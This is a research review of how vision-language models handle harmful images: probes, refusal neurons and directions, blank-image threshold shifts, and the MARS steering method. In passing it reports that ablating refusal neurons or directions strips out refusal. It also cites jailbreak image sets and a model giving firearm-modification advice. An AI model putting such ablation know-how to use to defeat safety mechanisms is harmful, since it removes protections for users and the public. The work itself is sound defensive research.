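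The defence made harmful inputs easier to detect. In LLaVA-1.5, a linear probe's accuracy on harmful requests from the VLGuard dataset rose from 59% to 94%. But the benefit doesn't seem to depend on sending information from a later layer back to an earlier one. In Qwen-VL, using layer 7 to modify layer 9 gave an overall accuracy of 95.7%, compared with 98.5% for using layer 18 to modify layer 17. The refusals came from the probe, which blocked any request it classified as harmful, so the experiment doesn't show that better information would trigger the model's own refusal mechanism.

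Some of the team's results fit the other explanation better. A probe on MiniGPT-v2's unmodified output for the first token detected 98.7% of the harmful requests in MM-SafetyBench, yet the model answered 98.9% of them. The difference between datasets may inflate the probe's score here too. If the probe was detecting harm, however, the information lasted to the end of the network but rarely stopped the model from answering. Wang and colleagues likewise conclude that the model's internal representation of risk doesn't consistently affect its output.

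### Does the model recognise harm without refusing?

Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, paired each unsafe image with two requests that had the same intent, one with explicitly harmful wording and one with benign wording. They then projected activations from layer 22 of Qwen3-VL-8B and layer 30 of Gemma 3 12B onto a refusal axis and a second axis for other aspects of meaning.

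The two versions of a request were close together on the meaning axis but clearly apart on the refusal axis, since only explicit wording moved the activations toward refusal. In a pilot test, the model responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the harm was in the text, but to only 53.3% when it was in the picture.

Because the image stayed the same, this comparison shows how strongly harmful wording affects the signal along the refusal direction, but not how much a harmful image contributes. *V-DEAL* (2026) used video to make a more direct comparison. Harmful footage with a benign question usually produced a weaker signal along the refusal direction than a harmful question in text did. *V-DEAL* attributes this to a failure to turn recognised risk into a strong enough refusal signal.

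Xiao and colleagues inspected 200 of Qwen3-VL-8B's failures. In 37%, the answer did not address the risky part of the input. In the other 63%, the model responded to that part but raised no safety concern. For example, it identified an object as a firearm and then gave advice on swapping its components.

The same team suggests that refusal-related layers attend too little to visual risks. Harmful words received 16.2% of the attention to text, while image tokens with harmful meanings received only 3.0% of the attention to the image. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because attention to an image is usually spread over many more tokens than attention to a short request.

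Li, Yao and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that a model can distinguish harmful images from harmless ones without using the difference to refuse. Without changing any weights, they trained a fixed set of extra inputs, called security tensors, to make a model refuse harmful images. A tensor was either a small change added to every image or a series of artificial tokens placed between the image and the text. Of the 1,000 training examples, 400 paired harmful images with benign text and another 400 paired harmless images with nearly identical text, so the tensors couldn't succeed by triggering refusals based on the text alone.

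| Model | Harmful requests refused | With artificial tokens | Harmless requests refused | With artificial tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 24.8% | 81.9% | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 19.0% | 65.6% | 0.5% | 1.75% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.7% | 52.0% | 0% | 1.5% |

Every request included the same artificial tokens, so the tokens could not indicate which images were harmful. The model must already have been able to extract that information from the image. The effect also extended to kinds of harm missing from the training examples. With the tokens, Llama 3.2 Vision refused 92.7% of privacy-related requests, up from 34.8%.

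In Llama 3.2 Vision, the tensors changed activations much more for harmful images than for harmless ones. This difference grew across roughly layers 9 to 20, where harmful and harmless text also diverge. Li, Yao and colleagues conclude that the tensors reactivate the text safety layers. This is plausible, but they measured how far the activations moved and did not test whether harmful text moves them in the same direction. The overlap in layers could also arise if the tensors created a new route to refusal through the same layers.

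Recognition without refusal also occurs in text-only models. *HARC* found that the directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge in some layers, most strongly in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. An image may therefore expose a connection between harmfulness and refusal that was already weak in the text model.

### Testing both explanations on the same inputs

*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* provides the strongest test of the two explanations. Each input pairs an image with a request. Both are harmless on their own, but the combination can be unsafe, for example when an edit turns a traffic light red or changes "behind" a cliff-edge railing to "beyond" it. Three models judged whether each combination was safe and, separately, answered a question about what the edited region showed.

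The models classified unsafe images as safe in 78 cases. In 61 of these, the models correctly answered the question about the edited region, so most failures happened after they had detected the relevant detail.

To find when this information reaches the final token, the team copied an activation from the safe version of an input into the unsafe version, one layer at a time. They measured the effect as

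$$R = \frac{\tilde P - P_{\text{unsafe}}}{P_{\text{safe}} - P_{\text{unsafe}}},$$

where $P_{\text{safe}}$ and $P_{\text{unsafe}}$ are the probabilities of a "safe" verdict for the two original inputs and $\tilde P$ is the probability after copying. A value of 0 means that copying had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the safe verdict. The table gives the first layer at which copying the final token's activation produced an average above 0.5. The last two models are newer ones that the team used to check the result.

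| Model | Layers | When a word changes | When part of the image changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 45 | 44 |
| InternVL3-8B | 28 | 19 | 18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 26 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 30 | 17 | 19 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 52 | 28 | 29 |

In the first three models, information about danger from an image and from a word reaches the final token at layers no more than one apart. This is strong evidence that visual information does not generally arrive too late, although the layer numbers come only from pairs that the models judged correctly.

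Xiao and colleagues' results for Gemma 3 12B also count against it. They could raise refusal substantially by adding a harmful-text direction anywhere from about layer 20 to layer 48. The safety verdict reaches the final token at layer 26, so the model still has many layers in which it could turn the verdict into a refusal. The intervention shows that refusal is still possible in late layers, though it doesn't prove that the model normally makes the decision there.

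In 59 image pairs, the model detected the hazard but called both images safe, and much of the information about the hazard was lost between the image and the text after it. The activations in the edited region changed as much as they did in correctly judged pairs, but those at the text positions after the image moved only 9–20% as far toward "unsafe". When the question was only about what the picture showed, the corresponding figure was 75–85%, so the model could pass this information on to the text but passed on much less of it when judging safety.

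Strengthening the text's attention to the image tokens that pushed it most toward "unsafe" recovered 32 of the 59 missed hazards. The same change in later layers recovered only one. Information about the danger therefore has to reach the text in the layers where the text takes in the image, because the model has little chance to transfer it later.

These results favour the "not connected" explanation, but they also show that "recognised" can refer to either the object or the harm. A model that correctly reports a red light has recognised the relevant object, but may not have worked out that crossing would be dangerous. Xiao and colleagues' firearm example has the same ambiguity. In many failures, the model may recognise the object but not the harm, rather than recognise the harm and fail to refuse.

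The experiment also measured yes-or-no safety verdicts, but a model may still answer a request it classifies as unsafe. There is some evidence that the verdict affects ordinary answers. When activations were moved toward "unsafe" along the verdict direction, the share of free-form answers that warned of a risk rose from 42–53% to 60–82%.

### Fusion design or safety training?

None of these studies includes an early-fusion model as a control, so they can't show that adapter-based design causes the difference between text and images. The closest is Gemma 4 26B, which Google calls natively multimodal but which has an image encoder. It detected the hazard in 25 of the 32 unsafe images that it classified as safe, so the same kind of failure occurs in a model described as natively multimodal.

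Safety training data may matter more than fusion design. Lee and colleagues trained two copies of an adapter-based model, Tulu-2-VL, to prefer safe answers, one using text alone and the other using image–text examples. Text-only training reduced the rate of harmful answers on image benchmarks from 95.4% to only 90.8%. Image–text training reduced it to 14.0%, although images entered both copies the same way. An early-fusion model that learned to refuse mainly from text could therefore have the same weakness.

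A useful control would be to give an early-fusion model and an adapter-based model the same text-only safety training and compare their responses to harmful photographs. If both models refused harmful text but only the early-fusion model's safety layers responded to the photographs, that would be evidence that fusion design matters.

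## Refusal neurons in ten models: concentrated for text, diffuse for images

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* is the nearest existing substitute for such a control. Li and colleagues searched ten models, six of which they class as adapted and four as natively multimodal, for single neurons that make the model refuse. Unlike most research on fusion design, the study uses harmful text and harmful pictures throughout. Every model had dozens of refusal neurons for text, but none had more than nine for images. Both groups showed this pattern, so Li and colleagues suggest that the way the image side is attached does not fully explain it. The neuron counts for text are solid, but the inference about fusion is much weaker, as is the related claim that text refusal occupies about five directions while visual refusal needs at least fifty.

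### Separating the picture from the question

An image always reaches these models with some text, so a refusal could be a response to either. To separate the two, Li and colleagues presented each of 472 harmful intentions in 24 ways, combining three kinds of question with eight image conditions. The question was the harmful request itself, an unrelated harmless question, or a neutral request to list the steps of the activity in the picture. The image conditions were no image, a blank image, random noise, an everyday photograph, a harmful scene, and three pictures of the harmful request written in different lettering. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was a refusal.

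The table gives refusal rates in per cent for the most informative combinations.

| Model | Group | Harmful request, no image | Harmful request, harmful scene | Harmless question, everyday photo | Harmless question, harmful scene | Neutral request, harmful scene | Neutral request, harmful writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | adapted | 90.7 | 76.9 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 62.1 | 78.8 |
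| Qwen3-VL-2B | adapted | 85.6 | 95.6 | 37.1 | 41.6 | 56.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | adapted | 97.0 | 98.1 | 17.7 | 25.4 | 89.2 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | adapted | 97.8 | 96.8 | 8.8 | 24.8 | 88.7 | 97.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | adapted | 92.3 | 91.5 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 57.8 | 89.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | adapted | 90.9 | 87.4 | 7.1 | 8.4 | 55.4 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | native | 99.6 | 98.1 | 10.8 | 17.5 | 93.4 | 100.0 |
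| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | native | 98.5 | 97.5 | 10.8 | 17.5 | 50.8 | 93.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | native | 94.5 | 99.5 | 19.2 | 17.4 | 89.1 | 99.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | native | 79.2 | 67.8 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 61.7 |

Li and colleagues conclude that refusal "depends primarily on the text query, not the image". Most models refuse a harmful request whatever the picture, and a harmful scene seldom leads to a refusal when the question is harmless.

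With the neutral request, which is worded the same for every picture, every model refuses pictures of harmful writing more often than pictures of harmful scenes. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model reading the words in the picture, which triggers its text refusal mechanism. Another possible explanation is that the writing is more explicit, since it states the harmful request outright while a scene only implies it.

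The models also refused harmless questions more often when an image was attached, which complicates the conclusion. Averaged over the published figures for the ten models, the refusal rate for these questions was 2.6% with no image, 13.9% with an everyday photograph and 18.0% with a harmful scene. Most of the increase came from adding any photograph at all. Some of the responses counted as refusals may only point out that the picture is unrelated to the question.

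### What a blank image changes

*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* calls Li and colleagues' conclusion incorrect. The study tested 17 open models, five of them with reasoning both off and on, for 22 settings. Each model received 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky, with and without a plain white image.

Using both kinds of request makes it possible to separate a model's willingness to refuse from its ability to tell the two kinds apart. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, $F$ the share of harmless ones, and $z$ the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Signal detection theory then defines a separation $d'$ and a threshold $c$:

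$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac12\big(z(H) + z(F)\big).$$

A lower $c$ means that the model refuses more readily. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the blank image raised refusal of harmful requests from 90.1% to 96.8% and of harmless ones from 40.0% to 74.1%, which lowered $c$ from −0.52 to −1.25. The model became much stricter and slightly worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

The threshold moved clearly in 17 of the 22 settings, becoming stricter in ten and looser in seven. In one LLaVA-1.5 checkpoint, refusal of harmful requests fell from 61.8% to 29.3%. Fourteen settings showed a clear change on both sets of requests, and in all fourteen the two sets moved in the same direction.

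An everyday photograph had nearly the same effect as a blank image, with a correlation of 0.97 across settings. Neutral text of the same length as the image did not reproduce the shift in 11 of the 15 settings where this comparison was possible. In the other four, the extra length could explain the shift.

Li and colleagues' test set was poorly suited to detecting such a shift. They kept only intentions that at least eight of their ten models refused as plain text, so refusal started near its ceiling, where even a large shift can be hard to see. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the blank image raised refusal of risky-sounding harmless requests from 50.3% to 77.6%, but refusal of harmful ones only from 96.9% to 98.5%.

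The reply disproves "not the image" but not "primarily on the text query". In all 22 settings, the gap between harmful and harmless requests without an image is larger than the change the blank image caused in either set. The photograph results also fit Li and colleagues' observation that what a picture shows often matters little. Similarly, *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* found that harmless and jailbreak images shifted activations in nearly the same direction in five adapter-based models, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 at all three layers tested in each model.

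The blank image seems to act late in the prompt. In 19 settings it came after the request, so with causal attention it could not change the activations at the request's tokens, but the threshold still moved clearly in 14 of them. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the team took the average change that the image causes at the last input token and added it to harmless requests without an image. Refusals rose from 44 to 65 out of 100, compared with 81 for the image itself and 39 for a random direction of the same size. Li and colleagues also looked for refusal neurons at the last input token.

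### Searching for neurons that cause refusal

In this study, a neuron is a single number in the output of an attention or MLP component. Each model has about a million neurons, too many to test one by one, so Li and colleagues searched in stages. They first trained linear probes to separate harmful inputs the model refused from harmless ones it answered, and kept the roughly 2,000 neurons with the strongest signal.

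The next stage was a causal test. The team held each of the highest-ranked candidates at its average level on harmless inputs, and compared the resulting drop in the probability of an opening refusal with the drops for 300 control neurons:

$$Z_n = \frac{\overline{\Delta P}_n - \mu_{\text{control}}}{\sigma_{\text{control}}},$$

where $\overline{\Delta P}_n$ is the average drop for neuron $n$, and $\mu_{\text{control}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{control}}$ are the mean and standard deviation for the controls. A neuron counted only if its effect remained significant after a correction for the many tests.

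They then ran the search twice more with the confirmed neurons held at their level for harmless inputs, because other neurons can take over when the main ones are suppressed. The first round found only 38% to 78% of each model's final set for text. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons.

For images, the team used 2,417 harmful and 2,417 harmless pictures, all with the neutral request. They applied the same criteria as for text and searched one more component of each layer. They found 0 to 9 neurons per model for images, compared with 48 to 130 for text, so a narrower search can't explain the difference.

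The two sets also differed in their effect on refusal. With harmful requests, holding the text neurons at their harmless level lowered refusal by an average of 43 points across all eight image conditions, while doing the same to the image neurons changed it by about 1 point. With the neutral request and a harmful scene, holding the text neurons at that level lowered refusal by 20 points. Doing so to the image neurons had no consistent effect, with changes ranging from −6.9 to +24.0 points.

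The 20-point drop suggests that models partly rely on the same neurons to refuse harmful pictures as to refuse harmful text. On average, the text neurons account for about 47% of each model's original refusals of harmful requests and 30% of its original refusals of harmful scenes. In two models they matter more for scenes. Qwen3.5-9B's refusal rate fell 32.7 points for harmful scenes and 8.0 for harmful requests, and Qwen3-VL-8B's fell 14.5 and 11.1.

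Shared refusal neurons do not imply a shared representation of harm. The neurons may help produce a refusal after an earlier part of the network has detected the harm, by whatever route. In some models they may affect little more than the wording of the answer. On a separate set of harmful text requests, removing them from Qwen3.5-9B reduced the share of answers with stock refusal phrases by 30.5 points, but reduced the share that GPT-4o judged to be refusals by only 7.5 points.

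A model with few visual refusal neurons may still represent visual harm. *MMAligner* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL's refusal rate for unsafe inputs dropped from roughly 80% to below 50% when an image was added to the text. Based on checks in the four open models it tested, the paper attributes the drop to a failure of the safety mechanism and rules out a failure to recognise the harmful intent.

### How diffuse is refusal of images?

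Li and colleagues found that removing the image neurons lowered refusal by 2.8 to 40 points, with a median of 17, on held-out images from the same sources as those used to find the neurons. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing a single neuron caused the full 40-point drop. On such familiar images, the results count against their description of visual refusal as diffuse, meaning that no small set of single neurons controls it.

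In seven of the eight models that had any of these neurons, removing them changed refusal on new images by less than 4 points. Li and colleagues think the neurons respond to surface features of the images used to find them. Of the harmful images in that set, 82.5% came from a single dataset, BeaverTails-V, and it remains open whether a more varied set would turn up neurons that generalise.

The search found no image neurons in Gemma-4-31B or GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. Gemma-4-31B refused more than 90% of the harmful search pictures, so there were plenty of refusals to trace. But GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused only 5.7%, so its result is uninformative, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

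A mechanism can also look diffuse when measured neuron by neuron but be concentrated in another kind of unit, such as an attention head. Suppose one head signals visual harm by adding a vector of length 1, spread evenly over the 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream. Each dimension changes by only 1/64, so testing dimensions one at a time would show almost no effect, even though the whole signal comes from one head.

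*Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence for attention heads that help detect harmful requests. The team trained a linear probe on each head's output to detect malicious image–text prompts. For a small subset of heads, the probes were more than 80% accurate even with only two training examples. Removing 32 of these heads lowered refusal by 15% and left general ability almost unchanged. The harmless prompts came from a different source than the malicious ones, so the probes' accuracy may partly reflect differences between the datasets. Wang and colleagues also found that a few heads strongly affected refusal of harmful image–text requests.

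Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*. They compared inputs whose harm comes mainly from the image with inputs whose harm comes mainly from the text. In Qwen3-VL-8B, which Li and colleagues also studied, the safety neurons for the two kinds of input overlapped by 70% to 80%.

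Much of the disagreement comes from how the two studies selected neurons. Shi and colleagues took the 3% of neurons in each layer that contributed most on harmful inputs, then dropped those that also ranked highly on harmless ones. Li and colleagues' text neurons make up less than 0.01% of a model, and each passed a separate causal test. Shi and colleagues' looser rule probably admits neurons that respond to the benchmark's style, since both kinds of harmful input came from one benchmark and the harmless inputs came from another. Such neurons would appear in the sets for both kinds of harmful input and raise the overlap.

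The neurons Shi and colleagues identified do matter as a group, however. Masking them raised the rate of unsafe answers from 30.7% to 51.2% when the danger was mainly in the image, and from 19.6% to 58.4% when it was mainly in the text. Masking random neurons had little effect. The two studies therefore agree that a small part of the network supports refusal for both modalities, and that refusal depends on it more heavily for text.

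### Five directions or fifty?

Li and colleagues also asked how many directions in activation space refusal occupies. At one layer, they found the $k$ directions that best separate harmful from harmless activations, removed them, and counted how many answers still contained a refusal phrase. They report that the effect of removing directions levels off at about five for text but keeps growing up to fifty for images.

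The detailed figures are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table shows the change in refusal in percentage points, with the same number of random directions as a control. The "net" columns are the result minus the control.

| Directions removed | Text | Text, random | Text, net | Images | Images, random | Images, net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −30 | −5 | −25 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −33 | −7 | −26 |
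| 5 | −5 | −1 | −4 | −33 | −11 | −22 |
| 10 | −6 | −1 | −5 | −40 | −13 | −27 |
| 20 | −6 | −2 | −4 | −37 | −15 | −22 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −3 | −53 | −25 | −28 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −4 | −43 | −16 | −27 |

Once the random control is subtracted, visual refusal in Qwen2.5-VL looks closer to one-dimensional than to fifty-dimensional, because one direction achieves 25 of the 28 points that fifty achieve. Li and colleagues say that the asymmetry survives this adjustment because the net effect for images deepens from −22 to −28, but they start that comparison at five directions, where the net effect is smallest. The raw effect grows by 20 points between five and fifty directions, and random directions reproduce 14 of those points.

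The problem with the text half of the claim is that the five directions evidently missed most of what controls text refusal. Removing them lowered refusal by only 5 points, while removing the 105 text neurons from the same model lowered refusal of harmful requests by 72 points. The early levelling-off is therefore weak evidence of how many directions text refusal needs. Li and colleagues intervened at a single layer, which may explain the small effect. Arditi and colleagues removed one direction at every layer and largely disabled refusal in text-only models.

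An appendix extends the test to four more models. Each pair of numbers gives the change in refusal with five directions removed, then with fifty.

| Model | Group | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | adapted | −5, −6 | −33, −53 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | adapted | −7, −9 | −7, −42 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | adapted | −2, −7 | −4, −19 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | adapted | −3, −8 | −13, −22 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | native | −48, −52 | not measured |

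The strongest evidence that text refusal is concentrated in a few directions comes from GLM-4.1V, where five directions produce a large effect and 45 more add little. But GLM-4.1V refused too few harmful images to measure visual refusal. The evidence that visual refusal is high-dimensional therefore comes from four adapter-based Qwen models and no native ones.

Only Qwen2.5-VL was also tested with random directions, and the other models need the same control. Removing fifty chosen directions lowered refusal by 19 points in Qwen3-VL-8B and 22 points in Qwen3-VL-32B, both smaller drops than removing fifty random directions caused in Qwen2.5-VL. Qwen3-VL-2B best supports the original claim, with a rise from 7 to 42 points, though random directions might explain part of that too. Li and colleagues also caution that they cannot distinguish the dimensionality of visual safety from that of visual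 information in general.

### Six adapted models against four native ones

Li and colleagues publish results for each model but no group averages. The averages below are new calculations from those results, with the range in brackets. The last four rows give the change in refusal, in points, after removing a set of neurons.

| Measure | Six adapted models | Four native models |
|---|---|---|
| Text neurons | 79.5 (48 to 105) | 101 (51 to 130) |
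| Image neurons | 3.8 (1 to 9) | 4.3 (0 to 9) |
| Text neurons removed, harmful request | −48.2 (−87.0 to −11.1) | −34.9 (−65.0 to −8.0) |
| Text neurons removed, harmful scene | −21.5 (−26.3 to −13.6) | −17.0 (−32.7 to +0.2) |
| Image neurons removed, harmful request | +1.2 (−0.8 to +6.4) | −1.0 (two models) |
| Image neurons removed, harmful scene | +5.7 (−6.9 to +24.0) | +3.4 (two models) |

The ranges for native and adapted models overlap on every measure. The largest gap between their averages is 13 points, for text neurons and harmful requests, with a standard error of about 17. For harmful scenes, the gap comes entirely from GLM-4.1V, which refuses so few of them that removing neurons can hardly lower its refusal rate. Without GLM-4.1V, the native average is −22.8, a slightly larger drop than the adapted average.

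With so few models and so much variation, a real difference of 30 points between the groups could easily go unnoticed. The ten models are also not all independent. The two Qwen3.5-9B entries are probably the same weights, because the blank-image experiments switch reasoning on and off within a single Qwen3.5-9B checkpoint. That would leave three native models. All six adapted models are built on Qwen text models, including InternVL3.5, which starts from Qwen3.

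The groups differ in more than fusion design. According to the model card on FriendliAI, a model-hosting site, 24 of Qwen3.5-9B's 32 layers use linear attention, which takes less compute than standard attention. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) describes a training framework centred on reasoning. Each developer also does its own safety training, which may well affect refusal neurons more than how images enter the model does.

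The comparison is also, at best, a test of joint training rather than of early fusion in the strict sense. None of the four native models turns images into discrete codes the way Chameleon and Emu3 do. Qwen says that Qwen3.5 had "early fusion training on multimodal tokens", but the model still has an image encoder, as does Gemma-4-31B.

The blank-image results give little support to joint training. Qwen3.5-9B was among the few models whose refusal threshold did not clearly move, but with reasoning off it already refused 87.4% of the harmless requests and 99.2% of the harmful ones without an image, so it had little room to become stricter. When *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* replaced the single blank image with four small ones, the model became clearly looser.

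Running the same neuron search on Chameleon or Emu3 would address the fusion question more directly. The search would work only if the model refused harmful images often enough for those refusals to be traced, which GLM-4.1V did not.

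## Using a text refusal direction on images

Strengthening a refusal direction learned from text can make a model refuse harmful images, even if the model has few refusal neurons for images. When D'Incà and colleagues did this in five models, the share of harmful images refused rose by 25 to 68 percentage points. But without a correction, the same method made one model refuse 99% of harmless images.

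### Strengthening refusal

The refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activations on refused and accepted requests. The team computed it at the last input token, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless text-only instructions. The activations came from the multimodal model itself, after its training on images.

The basic steering formula multiplies an activation's component along the refusal direction by $1+\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the steering strength. This pushes activations with a positive component further toward refusal and those with a negative component further toward acceptance. The formula therefore helps only if harmful inputs have positive components and harmless inputs have negative ones.

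In a pilot test, D'Incà and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL3.5-8B caption images from ViSU, a collection of paired safe and unsafe images. They steered one layer at a time with $\alpha = 1$. At most layers, the models refused unsafe images more often than safe ones, so the text direction carried some information about harm in images. But at layer 10, Gemma 3 refused 96.4% of the safe images. Stronger steering made Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 refuse more safe images, and Gemma 3 was already less safe at $\alpha = 2$.

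### What all images have in common

When the team plotted Gemma 3's activations, safe and unsafe pictures both lay far toward the refusal side. To measure how well the direction tells them apart, they defined a separation score:

$$\mathrm{Sep}^{(l)} = \overline{\cos\big(h_{\text{unsafe}}^{(l)}, \hat r^{(l)}\big)} - \overline{\cos\big(h_{\text{safe}}^{(l)}, \hat r^{(l)}\big)},$$

where the bars are averages over pictures. The score was low in all three models and close to zero in Gemma 3. The team's explanation is that every image adds a common component to the last input token, whatever the image shows, and that this component points partly along the refusal direction.

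The common component was estimated by averaging each model's activations on images of random colours. This average, $\mu_{\text{neutral}}$, was subtracted from the activation for each picture. After this re-centring, the separation score rose across layers in all three models. Eight coloured images worked nearly as well as 128.

In a two-dimensional example of the subtraction, the first coordinate is the component along the refusal direction and the second is some other property that images share.

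| Input | Activation | After subtracting (6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless text | (−2, 0) | – |
| Harmful text | (2, 0) | – |
| Average coloured image | (6, 9) | (0, 0) |
| Harmless photograph | (5, 9) | (−1, 0) |
| Harmful photograph | (7, 9) | (1, 0) |

A threshold learned from text would be at 0, halfway between the two kinds of text. It would flag both photographs, which are at 5 and 7. Steering with $\alpha = 1$ would double these values to 10 and 14, far above the 2 that is typical of harmful text. After re-centring, the photographs are at −1 and 1, so the text threshold separates them correctly.

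In this example, the refusal direction transfers from text to images but the threshold doesn't. The photographs are 2 apart along that direction before and after re-centring, so re-centring adds no information about harm. A probe trained on images could have separated them without re-centring by placing its threshold at 6. The separation score still rises from 0.13 to 2 because cosine similarity also depends on the component that all images share.

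Re-centring works only if coloured images fall between harmless and harmful photographs along the refusal direction. If the coloured images averaged (4, 9), the harmless and harmful photographs would end up at 1 and 3, and the threshold would still flag both.

The common component doesn't make a model refuse on its own. Without steering, the five models refused at most 0.5% of the safe ViSU pictures, even though the pictures' activations lay toward refusal in the models examined. An activation position associated with refusal in text therefore doesn't have the same effect when an image is present.

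Studies also disagree on whether the common component points toward refusal. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* compared the average shift caused by an image with a direction computed from refused and answered text. The two overlapped in all 15 combinations of model and layer, with a mean cosine of 0.35, but the image pushed the models toward compliance. The audit used only requests that the models refused as text, so an image could lower refusal but not raise it, which may explain part of the disagreement. The models also differ, and *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* found that a blank image makes some of them stricter and others looser. Developers would therefore need to measure the common component separately for each model.

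### When to steer, how far and at which layer

D'Incà and colleagues built re-centring into a method called MARS. It steers only when the re-centred activation, $h_c = h - \mu_{\text{neutral}}$, has a positive component along the refusal direction. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the rule is

$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \rho\,\hat r & \text{if } \langle h_c, \hat r\rangle > 0,\\ h & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad \rho = \min\big(\lVert h_c - \mu_{\text{acc}}\rVert,\ \lVert h_c - \mu_{\text{ref}}\rVert\big).$$

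Here $\mu_{\text{acc}}$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ are the centred averages for accepted and refused text. The distance to the nearer average limits how far steering can move an activation, to keep it out of regions the model rarely uses.

In the example, the harmless photograph at −1 stays where it is, and the harmful one at 1 moves by 1 to reach the refused text. However, a harmless photograph at 0.1 would move by 1.9, nearly twice as far. A small error in the estimated common component can therefore make the model refuse a harmless photograph.

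The layer choice needs no harmful images. For each layer, the team computed three scores on written prompts:

- how closely the refusal direction matches one computed from a different set of prompts;
- how often the nearer of the two averages correctly classifies a new prompt;
- how far harmless prompts lie on the safe side of the midpoint.

They rescaled the scores, added them up and chose the layer with the highest total. This gave layer 26 in Gemma 3, 25 in InternVL3.5, 23 in Qwen3-VL, and 22 in both Qwen3.5 and Molmo2, a model for images and video.

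Restricting the steering to one layer matters. When the team steered every layer at once, Gemma 3, Molmo2 and Qwen3.5 refused less than 1% of unsafe pictures. Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 refused more than that without steering. InternVL3.5 still refused 75.5%, but its accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult questions about images, fell from 36.5% to 18.0%.

### Results in five models

The table gives refusal rates and MMMU-Pro accuracy in per cent, without steering and then with MARS.

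| Model | Safe pictures refused | Unsafe pictures refused | HADES refused | Unsafe videos refused | MMMU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1 → 1.3 | 18.2 → 43.3 | 17.9 → 59.2 | – | 26.5 → 26.6 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 0.5 → 10.3 | 11.2 → 70.4 | 16.7 → 88.3 | 4.7 → 11.9 | 36.5 → 36.5 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1 → 7.3 | 0.2 → 68.1 | 17.2 → 95.8 | 28.8 → 69.2 | 34.8 → 34.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1 → 2.2 | 14.2 → 78.5 | 62.0 → 98.3 | 28.8 → 88.2 | 39.3 → 39.3 |
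| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1 → 0.6 | 22.9 → 51.1 | 65.3 → 99.5 | 26.2 → 78.2 | 35.6 → 24.5 |

For Molmo2, the appendix gives slightly lower figures with steering, 92.0% on HADES and 67.8% on videos.

The ViSU pictures in the first two columns provide the best evidence, because the models were asked to caption both the safe and the unsafe images. HADES, a set of jailbreak images, is a weaker test of whether the direction responds to a harmful scene. Its images also contain words, and the prompt asked the models to explain how to perform the activity named in the picture, so a model could have refused because of the words rather than the scene. Neither HADES nor the video test included harmless inputs, so their high refusal rates don't show that the models could tell harmful content from harmless.

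Video results varied widely. Refusals tripled in Qwen3-VL, but InternVL3.5 still answered 88% of the requests about unsafe videos. D'Incà and colleagues point out that InternVL3.5's relative gain, a factor of 2.5, is similar to the other models' gains. But its absolute gain is only 7 percentage points, compared with 59 for pictures.

The team counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot". This method can overstate safety. For InternVL3.5 on HADES, 88.3% of answers contained such a phrase, but a separate safety classifier judged only 79.8% to be safe. At least 8.5% of the answers therefore contained a refusal phrase but were judged unsafe.

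The method also worked on LLaVA-1.5-13B, which refused only 33 of the 100 harmful text instructions. Its refusal direction came from those 33 examples, but steering still raised its refusal rate by 28.1 points on unsafe ViSU pictures and by 32.1 points on HADES.

### How much of the gain comes from re-centring

D'Incà and colleagues also ran MARS without re-centring. This table shows the percentage of ViSU pictures that each model refused.

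| Model | Safe, not re-centred | Unsafe, not re-centred | Safe, re-centred | Unsafe, re-centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4.0 | 26.4 | 1.3 | 43.3 |
| InternVL3.5 | 63.9 | 72.8 | 10.3 | 70.4 |
| Molmo2 | 99.2 | 97.1 | 7.3 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 14.8 | 97.9 | 2.2 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 5.3 | 66.4 | 0.6 | 51.1 |

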